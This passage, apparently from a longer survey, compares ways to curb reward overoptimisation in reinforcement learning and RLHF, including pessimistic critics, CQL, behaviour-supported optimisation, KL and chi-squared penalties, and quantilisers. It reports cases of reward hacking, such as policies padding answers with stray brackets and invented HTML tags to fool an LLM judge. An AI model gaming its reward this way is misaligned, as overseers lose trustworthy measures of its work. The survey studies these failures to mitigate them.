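In the thermostat example, suppose one critic estimates the value of being at 69°F as 5 and the other estimates it as 4.2. The target for "on at 67°F" uses the lower estimate, so it is 1 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 4.78. With the first critic alone, it would be 5.5.

The minimum of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them. In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) use this to rewrite the minimum of two value estimates as their average minus a penalty on disagreement. Taking the minimum is therefore the basic form of pessimism in which the penalty has a fixed weight. The resulting estimates can be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this to overestimation. The policy avoids actions with low values, so underestimates spread less than overestimates do.

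They combined the rule with two other changes in an algorithm called TD3 and then removed each change in turn. The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps:

| Simulated robot | Full TD3 | Without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

The minimum was worth a great deal on three robots and nothing on HalfCheetah. Researchers still build on it: *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, uses TD3 as the base for part of its own work. (A learner can also lower its values by learning faster from bad surprises than from good ones.)

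However, the two critics share their training data and target, so they can make the same mistake. Taking the minimum of their estimates seems too weak offline, where the learner cannot test an overrated action. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that taking the minimum over several critics still tended to overestimate the policy's value on fixed datasets.

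### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, worked out what a learner needs in order to be safe offline. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, handles a task of H steps by starting at the last step and working back. At each step h it does the following:

1. For every state and action, estimate from the dataset the reward plus the value of the next state, which the algorithm has already computed.
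2. Subtract a penalty Γₕ(s, a).
3. Clip the result to the possible range. With rewards between 0 and 1, this runs from 0 to the number of steps left.
4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and pass that result back as the state's value.

The penalty has to be a valid margin of error. With high probability, the estimates in the first step must lie within Γ of the truth for all states, actions and steps at once. Under that condition, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the optimal policy π\* by at most

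V^π\*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E_π\*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

The average on the right is over the states and actions that the *optimal* policy would visit, so the bound does not depend on how well the data cover any others.

The reason is easiest to see with a single step. Let r̂ be the estimated reward, â the action the learner picks and a\* the best action. Then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ r̂(a\*) − Γ(a\*) ≥ r(a\*) − 2Γ(a\*)

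The first and last inequalities hold because Γ is a valid margin. The middle one holds because the learner picked â for having the highest estimate after the penalty. The final bound therefore depends only on the uncertainty about the best action, not the uncertainty about â. Without the penalty, the learner can choose a bad action that appears once in the dataset and happened to get a high reward. A learner without pessimism therefore needs good data on the bad actions as well.

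In the extended example, the guarantee applies only if the margin on C is at least 0.9, the size of the error. C would then score at most 0.1, and the learner would still take the safe outcome. The best policy enters and picks B, whose margin is 0.10, so the bound on the loss is 0.20, while the actual loss is 0.05. The learner makes the same choice with the table's margin of 0.60, but the guarantee no longer applies.

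Jin and colleagues construct a valid margin for linear problems, in which d known features of a state and action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. The margin is

Γ(s, a) = c · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where φ is the feature vector, c is a scaling constant, and Λ adds up the feature vectors in the dataset. The margin is wide for combinations of features that the data rarely contain. If the dataset covers the optimal policy well, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes, so four times as much data halves it. No algorithm can improve on this by more than factors that depend on d and H.

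### Pushing down high values

Neural networks have no such formula for a valid margin. Kumar and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates have to be very accurate to be of use offline, and that methods built on them had not performed well. Their own method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers values without measuring uncertainty. In its main form, the critic minimises

α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − E_π_D[Q(s, a)] ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

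where π_D is the behaviour policy and y is the usual Bellman target. The last term is the ordinary training error. The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest values in each state. The term after it pushes up the values of actions that occur in the data. The coefficient α sets the strength of both.

For a critic that can store each value separately, setting the derivative to zero gives

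Q(s, a) = y − α · ( μ(a|s) / π_D(a|s) − 1 )

where μ is the distribution of actions that the first term pushes down, here proportional to exp Q. An action loses value if μ favours it more than the data do, and otherwise gains a little. If the three-answer data follow the reference probabilities and α is 0.05, solving the equation gives A a value of 0.52, B 0.70 and C −0.01. CQL rejects C because it is rare in the data, and would do so even if C deserved its proxy reward of 1.0. It hardly touches B, so if both first choices are equally common in the data, a learner that maximises these values enters, picks B and earns the full 0.70.

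Averaged over μ, the correction is −α · Σₐ (μ − π_D)²/π_D, which is never positive. So when μ is the policy under evaluation, CQL's estimate of its value in each state is a lower bound on the true value. The estimates for individual actions can still be too high. With a finite dataset, α must also be large enough to outweigh sampling error, and the required α shrinks as the dataset grows. Without the term that raises the values of actions in the dataset, the estimate for every action would be below its true value, but the estimates would be lower than necessary.

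In tests on simulated robots, with four runs per task, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods when a single policy had produced the data. The large gains came on mixtures of random and expert behaviour, where a score of about 100 means expert performance:

| Dataset (random and expert) | Best earlier method | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 53.0 | 92.5 |

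The best evidence for caution in value estimates probably comes from a maze task. The dataset contained only pieces of good routes, so the learner had to join them, which requires propagating values back from the goal over many steps. On one version of the medium-sized maze, CQL scored 61.2, while every earlier method in the comparison scored zero.

Two findings count against treating CQL as a purely value-based form of caution. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the exact case, the policy that maximises CQL's values also maximises the return estimated from the data minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. In theory, then, CQL is also a policy regulariser, and only experiments that move the same penalty between actor and critic can show whether its location matters for neural networks. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that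 CQL performs worse on mixed datasets as the share of random behaviour grows. One would expect this weakness in a policy regulariser, and a likely reason for it is that staying close to the data then means staying close to random actions.

### Penalising whole value functions

Subtracting a margin from every action separately can make a learner too pessimistic. Suppose the data show that one of two states is worth 0.8 and the other 0.4, but not which is which. An action that leads to each state half the time is worth 0.6 either way. A learner that takes the lowest plausible value for each state separately will value the action at 0.4, even though the data rule out a value that low.

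Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by considering complete value functions, each of which assigns a value to every state and action. For each candidate policy π, they collect the set F_π of value functions that nearly satisfy the policy's Bellman equation on the dataset. They then choose

π̂ = argmax over π of { min over f in F_π of f(s₀, π) }

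where f(s₀, π) is the value that f gives the policy in the starting state s₀. Pessimism enters once, at the start, as a choice among complete explanations of the data. In the example with two states, both explanations value the action at 0.6, so the minimum is 0.6.

The resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. In linear problems with few actions, the method needs less data than pessimistic value iteration by a factor of about d. Searching every policy and every consistent value function is infeasible in large problems, so Xie and colleagues also give a practical approximation with slightly weaker guarantees.

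These foundations date from 2018 to 2021, and some later theoretical work examines when pessimism is enough. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, rank the conditions researchers place on the data. The strongest requires the behaviour policy to try every action in every reachable state. The weakest requires it to cover only what one optimal policy would do, which they consider arguably the least that accurate learning can need. Steier points out that existing offline guarantees assume the learner's function class can represent the true values exactly, and that little theory covers the case where it can't. He advises practitioners to estimate coverage before they deploy an offline policy, and to hold back if coverage is poor.

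### Unsupported tokens in language models

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2025) applies this kind of caution to language models. Its "behaviour policy" is the distribution of next tokens in the responses used to train the reward model. A token is supported if this distribution gives it a positive probability, and a response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

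They first checked whether the distinction between supported and unsupported responses tracks the reward model's errors. During ordinary PPO training, they compared the policy's responses with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of comparisons when the policy's response was supported, and on 58.1 per cent when it was unsupported. The gap was about 18 points in this run, and 9 and 16 points in two repeat runs. The share of unsupported responses rose during training.

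Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), changes the Bellman update:

- for a supported token, Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]
- for an unsupported token, Q(s, a) ← Q_min

where Q_min is the lowest possible return. For a policy that uses only supported tokens, the values of those tokens are exactly what they would be without any caution. This is an advantage over ensemble penalties and KL penalties, which can also lower the scores of good, familiar answers. In the exact case, Dai and colleagues prove that the policy improves at every round until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

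To estimate support, the method keeps the part of the reward model that predicts the next token, which reward models normally discard. One network then supplies both the score and the token probabilities, with almost no extra computation. Because the network rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero, the method treats any token with a probability below 0.0001 as unsupported and assigns a value of −15 to the text that ends with it.

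How strongly the penalty discourages an unsupported token depends on how PPO computes advantages. Suppose the critic values the text so far at 2, an unsupported token lowers the value to −15, and the following token raises it to 1. PPO adds up these changes, −17 and +16, multiplying the weight by λ at each step, which gives −17 + 16λ. At λ = 0.95, the sum is −1.8. At λ = 1, it is −1, the same as without the penalty. The method therefore needs λ below 1, so that the advantage relies partly on the critic's predictions.

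The main experiment used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, with a gold model of 8 billion parameters, a policy of 7 billion and proxies of three sizes. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with every proxy, and that reward kept rising. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models. BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at greater KL distances from the initial model than the KL penalty did at any strength tested. It kept its lead when the team added 15 per cent label noise.

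In a second experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged responses in place of a gold model. The table shows how often each policy won against the initial model:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Only BSPO kept improving. The comparison did not include PPO with a KL penalty, which would have been a stronger baseline. The published pseudo-code for BSPO also contains a KL penalty, so the change to the value estimates may not explain the whole result.

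The support test also protects only against text that the reward model has practically never seen. If answer C made up 1 per cent of the reward model's training data, it would be far above the threshold of 0.0001. BSPO would leave its value at 1.0, and the policy would choose it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the reward model being reliable on familiar text, and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

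### The price of avoiding the unknown

Pessimism can hurt a learner that can collect new data. In the extended example, the pessimistic learner takes the safe 0.65 every time and never enters the other state, so it never gathers the evidence that would narrow the margin on B and reveal a reliable 0.70. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the same term, with the sign reversed, as the bonus that online algorithms give uncertain actions to encourage exploration.

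Cetin and Celiktutan raise this objection to using the minimum of two critics, which they link to underestimation and poor exploration. They measured the bias in value estimates during online training and found that it varied between tasks, stages of training and even random seeds, so no fixed penalty could suit every case. They instead multiply the critics' disagreement by a weight, which they adjust continually during training to try to keep the average bias at zero. An optional extension starts with deliberately optimistic values. On Humanoid, a difficult simulated robot task, their method reached a score of 5,000 in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than the standard algorithm they built it on.

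This is a good reply to the charge that *correcting* values must slow learning, but it weakens much of the case for *pessimistic* values online, since the method aims for estimates that are neither too high nor too low. A defender can reasonably say that the right amount of pessimism depends on how risky and difficult trials are. While the dataset is fixed, or a trial could injure a patient, missing an improvement may be better than acting on an overestimate. When trials become safe and easy to run, the designer should reduce the penalty. Penalties based on uncertainty shrink wherever new data arrive, but a pessimistic learner may never collect data where they are most needed. With CQL, a designer who keeps α fixed will be more cautious than the growing dataset requires.

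### Training without a critic

A more basic difficulty with putting caution in value estimates for language models is that GRPO and similar methods have no learned value to lower. One answer is that critics can still work in language model training. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* limits its critic's predictions, which is a mild form of value caution, much like the clipping in pessimistic value iteration.

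Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, go further and train a language model through its token-level Q-values. They write these as

Q(s, a) = τ · log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s)

where τ is the weight on the KL penalty. The policy network and one extra output for V(s) are then enough to represent every Q-value, and training the Q-values trains the policy. On summarisation and dialogue with a model of about a billion parameters, the method did as well as PPO on the usual KL-penalised objective, for the same computation per update. A language model acting as judge preferred its responses to PPO's more often than not.

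The method does not lower doubtful values, so it provides no evidence that doing so helps. Under its formula, however, lowering one token's Q-value by c would divide that token's odds relative to every other token by exp(c/τ), so a cautious value estimate in this setting would also directly change the policy.

Brown and colleagues also note that in language-model training, the reward model's score arrives only at the end of a response. They therefore reject targets that look just one step ahead and use targets that also draw on the observed score. The more a target relies on that score, the less the critic's errors can compound, leaving less error for a cautious value to correct. The argument from bootstrapping is therefore much weaker for a single chatbot reply than for a robot in a maze. It may be stronger again for language-model agents that work through long tasks, if developers train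 them with bootstrapped values.

Without a critic, a designer could still use Dai and colleagues' support test by deducting a fixed amount from the reward of any response that contains an unsupported token. This would place the caution in the reward, where it would be less precise. Because all tokens in a GRPO response share one advantage, the deduction would penalize every token in the response equally.

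## The case for caution in the policy regulariser

A designer can correct a reward or value estimate only with some idea of where its errors lie, and ensembles and support tests can both miss some of them. People who favour the policy regulariser argue that nobody can list every error in a reward, but the reference policy has a track record, and a designer can limit how far training moves away from it. In the example with three answers, the proxy is accurate on average under the reference policy, and it keeps most of that accuracy under a policy that stays close, even if nobody has found the error on C.

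The KL penalty also takes little compute. It needs only the probabilities that two language models give to the same text, with no ensemble or critic, so it works with GRPO as well as with PPO. The penalty can prevent a collapse, as it did for the ordinary proxy in the summarisation experiment by Xu and colleagues.

### What the KL penalty aims at

For a single prompt, the policy maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β · E_π[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

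The solution uses the same substitution as the adversary formula for uncertain rewards. Define a version of the reference policy tilted towards high rewards:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Substitute this for r in the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

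β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π\*. So the ideal result of training is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1, as Lambert also derives.

The example shows how much depends on β:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.574 |
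| β = 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.15 |

When β is below about 0.145, training makes the policy worse than the reference policy. Even the best β, about 0.25, yields only 0.593, less than a sixth of the possible improvement over the reference policy. The proxy reward can't be used to choose β, because it keeps rising as β falls. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping.

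The weakness comes from the logarithm. A policy that always gives C pays a penalty of β × log 100, or 4.6β. If the reference policy gave C once in a million draws instead of once in a hundred, the penalty would be 13.8β, only three times as much. A large enough overestimate can easily outweigh that. (If reward errors have heavy tails, so that extreme overestimates are not very rare, even a small KL divergence may leave room to exploit them.)

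### A fixed reference and a limit on each update

PPO has another restraint, which people sometimes confuse with the KL penalty. It compares the new policy with the one that generated the current batch of answers. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 per cent more probable, raising its probability further brings no gain, so the update stops pushing. The same happens once a bad action has become 20 per cent less probable. An older algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, limits the KL divergence of each update directly, as Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain.

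These limits stop one noisy batch from wrecking the policy, but they do not tie it to any particular behaviour, because each limit is measured from the policy that the previous update produced. If the probability of C starts at 0.01 and grows by 20 per cent at each update, it passes 0.9 at the twenty-fifth. With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference and β = 0.2, it would settle at 0.07 however long training ran. A team that drops the KL penalty often still limits each update, but it loses the protection of a fixed reference.

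### Penalising rare answers more heavily

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, keep the fixed reference but replace the measure of distance. Their chi-squared divergence is

½ · E_ref[(π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1)²]

where the average is over answers from the reference policy. A policy that always gives C now pays 49.5β. If C were a one-in-a-million answer, the policy would pay about 500,000β, some ten thousand times as much.

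There is a better reason for this choice than severity. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that a reward model's average error under a new policy is at most

√(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error on the reward model's training data)

where χ² is the divergence without the factor ½, measured from the training data. The chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much optimisation can magnify an error that was small in training. Suppose the reward model in the example learned from the reference policy's answers. Its root mean squared error is then 0.09. For a policy that always gives C, the first factor is 10, so the bound is 0.9, which is exactly the error on C.

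With this penalty alone, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Probabilities now grow in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially:

| β | True reward with KL | True reward with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The same β does not make the two penalties equally strict, so comparing each at its best β is fairer. The KL penalty then reaches 0.593 and the chi-squared penalty 0.664. The last row shows that chi-squared regularisation also fails if β is too small.

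Huang and colleagues build the idea into DPO, which treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the reward, following the formula for the KL solution. Their version, χPO, replaces the logarithm with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

which corresponds to using both penalties at once. If rewards range from 0 to R, the ideal policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those factors are 11 and about 22,000.

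χPO provably does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of preference pairs. DPO can't match this guarantee, as the following example shows. Half the time, the reference policy gives a familiar answer worth 0.5. It also gives two rare answers, worth 1 and 0, with probability 1/(2n) each, and otherwise gives a worthless answer. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the fitted reward may rank the bad one above the good one. A small β then leads DPO to favour the bad rare answer, while a large β keeps it too close to the reference policy. With a suitable β, χPO mostly gives the familiar answer.

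The guarantee assumes that each answer has a single underlying score. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can form cycles, data that covers one good policy is no longer enough. Gupta and colleagues encountered the same problem when an opponent could play an answer nobody had evaluated.

In a preliminary experiment on summarising Reddit posts, a model with a billion parameters trained with each method, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline:

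| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting, shown in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it is less sensitive to a badly chosen β or to training for too long. This is useful because nobody knows the right β in advance, but the results come from one task and one small model.

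### Regularising the states visited

In a task with many steps, small changes to each action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy administers insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can score well on the proxy by giving slightly less insulin at every step than the base policy (the paper's name for the reference policy). Each dose is nearly normal, so a penalty on actions stays small, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

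They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. A policy that brings patients to dangerous glucose levels has a very different occupancy measure from one that doesn't, even if the two give similar doses.

Their argument begins with a definition of a reasonable proxy: one that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy earns. They then prove that

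gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² compares the two occupancy measures. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

In the example with three answers, the correlation r is 0.65. For the best policy under the chi-squared penalty, the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.05, and the actual gain is 0.09. For the policy that always gives C, it guarantees no gain. A designer can estimate r by having people label a sample of the base policy's behaviour, before seeing what the new policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost every penalty on action probabilities fails to give this kind of guarantee in general.

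Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so they train a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output estimates the ratio between the two measures, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the reward. They tested this on simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, the diabetes simulator and a small grid world. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

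| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

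In the glucose task, penalties on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the base policy. Penalties on the states and actions visited brought the score close to −43.4, which is what a policy trained on the true reward earned. Switching from KL to chi-squared made much less difference in this task, though it made a considerable difference in the grid world. These results use the best coefficient in each case, which a designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess.

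For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the reply is its only action. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty reached a gold reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty reached 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The distinction should matter more for language-model agents that use tools over many turns, where a few slightly unusual steps can lead to states the reference policy never reaches.

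### Flat regions and moving references

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) questions whether the policy has to stay close to the reference policy at all. The method aims to move the policy to where the reward is accurate, whether near or far, and uses flatness as a sign of accuracy. Suppose two answers differ only by a few stray brackets, yet the proxy scores one much higher. True quality rarely differs that much between such similar answers, so the gap is probably an error. A policy that exploits the error sits on a sharp peak, where a slight change in its parameters loses a lot of proxy reward.

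Part of this argument is exact. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers. Call a pair of answers sharp if they lie within a distance δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. The reward model's error in predicting preferences then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where P is the probability that two answers drawn from the policy form a sharp pair, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Fewer sharp pairs mean a lower minimum error. The step from flat parameters to fewer sharp pairs is weaker, because the proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The case for language models therefore has to rest on experiments.

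Reference resets, an existing technique, are one way to reach flatter regions. Training keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference policy with the current policy every few hundred steps. The formula for the KL solution suggests that this should make results worse, because the ideal policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref · exp(k · r/β), the same as after a single round with the weaker penalty β/k. In the example, four rounds at β = 0.2 would lower the true reward from 0.59 to 0.15.

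In the summarisation experiments, however, resets raised the win rate of one model with a billion parameters to 78.1 per cent, from 62.2 per cent with a fixed KL penalty, and clearly helped two of the other three models. The proxy reward was roughly what the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher than with a weaker fixed penalty. Gradually lowering β did not match the resets either. Within each round, the gradient kept shrinking after the proxy reward had levelled off, and the reward model's error on the policy's current answers shrank with it. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the long settling periods move the policy into flatter regions, an effect the formula does not account for because it describes only the end point of ideal training.

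Their own method, gradient regularisation, aims for flatness directly. It maximises the proxy reward J minus γ times the squared size of its gradient. Each update has four steps:

1. Generate answers, score them and compute the gradient.
2. Shift the parameters very slightly along that gradient.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same answers.
4. Use the difference between the two gradients to estimate which change would shrink the gradient, and add that change to the ordinary update.

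The extra computation is small. In one experiment the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

They compared it with a KL penalty and with no penalty. The first three rows below give win rates against reference answers, and the others give accuracy on school mathematics problems:

| Source of reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
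|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

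The judge was a small language model that could be fooled even though it was given the correct answer. Without a penalty, policies learned to get favourable judgements by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent before training to 1.9 per cent after.

Gradient regularisation also helped when a program checked the answers. On a harder set of mathematics problems, training without it improved accuracy at every level of difficulty for 250 steps. After that, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent, while accuracy on the easiest did not fall. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest questions rose to 16.2 per cent.

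The results are consistent, but the mathematics comparison is not quite fair to the KL penalty, because the team did not tune its strength there, though they did not tune γ there either. No model had more than 3 billion parameters. When they repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the most accurate reward model, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation. They also acknowledge that the reward can be wrong even in a flat region. A reward model that overrates all long answers by a similar amount has no sharp peak to avoid, so gradient regularisation would probably do little about the length bias common in RLHF.

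### What the pull holds back

A fixed reference also holds back good new behaviour. Suppose C deserved its proxy reward of 1.0. With a KL penalty and β = 0.2, the policy would still give C only 7 per cent of the time and earn 0.65 when it could have earned 1.0. The chi-squared penalty with the same β would reduce C to 3 per cent. An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero under either penalty. No choice of distance solves this, because the distance is the same whether C is good or bad.

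In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points with the rule-based check, but barely affected the larger model's. With the unreliable judge, the same penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. These results suggest that the objection is strongest when the reward is trustworthy, which is also when a designer has less need for the penalty.

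Supporters of the penalty also argue that it makes learning more efficient. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy has good coverage, the number of samples needed to come within a small gap ε of the best achievable objective grows as 1/ε with a KL penalty and as 1/ε² without one. Halving the gap therefore takes twice as many samples with the penalty and four times as many without it. But the first objective includes the penalty, so the faster rate applies to a more modest target.

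The other reply is that a reward measures only part of what a model can do. A mathematics score does not show whether the model's French has got worse. In work that Lambert describes, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that the more a model's KL divergence from its starting point grew during training on a new task, the more it forgot of its earlier tasks, with a close fit (R² = 0.96). This is a good reason to keep a model close to its starting point even when the reward is perfect. But the same work weakens the case for an explicit penalty. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tended to find solutions near the starting point without a penalty, because each update can only reinforce answers that the model already gives.

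### Who keeps the penalty

Current practice largely depends on how much developers trust the reward. In November 2026, Lambert reported that most RLHF implementations, whose rewards come from learned models, still use a KL penalty. He also reported that researchers often add other regularisers to stabilise one experiment and drop them in the next version. This is a reason for some caution about chi-squared penalties and gradient regularisation until large training runs have used them.

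For verifiable rewards, Ackermann and colleagues cite two open-weight models from 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, whose developers dropped the penalty to let the policy move further from the base model. They add that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Kimi K2's developers, who also released an open-weight model in 2025, kept the penalty to keep training stable. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such details, so these examples may not represent the largest training runs.

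Rewards from a language-model judge fall between these two cases. Pipelines for reasoning models increasingly need them, because a program cannot check a proof written in prose or the clarity of an explanation. A team that removed the KL penalty while a program checked the answers would be wise to reconsider when it switches to a judge.

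## The case for caution at decoding and sampling

A designer can also leave training unchanged and apply caution when the model answers a prompt. The model generates several answers, and a rule selects the one the user sees. The rule is separate from the model's weights, so the designer can replace it at any time or make it stricter for some prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) point out in *Best-of-Tails* that this approach avoids the expense of repeated retraining. It also works with models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

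Because the model does not change, it keeps all its earlier skills and cannot learn to exploit the scores. A selection rule starts from the same policy for every prompt, while each training update starts from a policy that earlier updates may already have moved towards overrated answers.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, from a 2016 workshop paper, is an early rule of this kind. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes it in an announcement, *New paper* (2015). The quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches a maximiser.

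Keeping only the top tenth of a distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by ten. In general,

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

where γ is the trusted distribution and Q is the quantiliser's. Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), never negative, which the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q

So a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the trusted distribution, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

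In the example with three answers, the hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer. That is 0.9 for C and zero for A and B, or 0.009 on average under the reference policy. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser gives C 10 per cent of the time and B the rest. Its average cost is 0.09, exactly ten times the reference policy's, and its true reward is 0.64. The best choice is q = 0.4, which takes in all of B and none of A and gives a true reward of 0.685, compared with 0.664 for the best chi-squared penalty in training. With q = 0.01, however, the quantiliser always gives C.

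Taylor also proved that the rule is optimal in one sense. If a designer knows only the hidden cost's average under the trusted distribution, then for any other rule, some quantiliser has a guarantee at least as good.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the case for quantilisation depends on what the utility function leaves out. If the function can omit benefits of unlimited size as well as costs, the trusted distribution may look acceptable only because large benefits offset large costs. A quantiliser could keep the costs and discard the benefits, so plain imitation then has the better guarantee.

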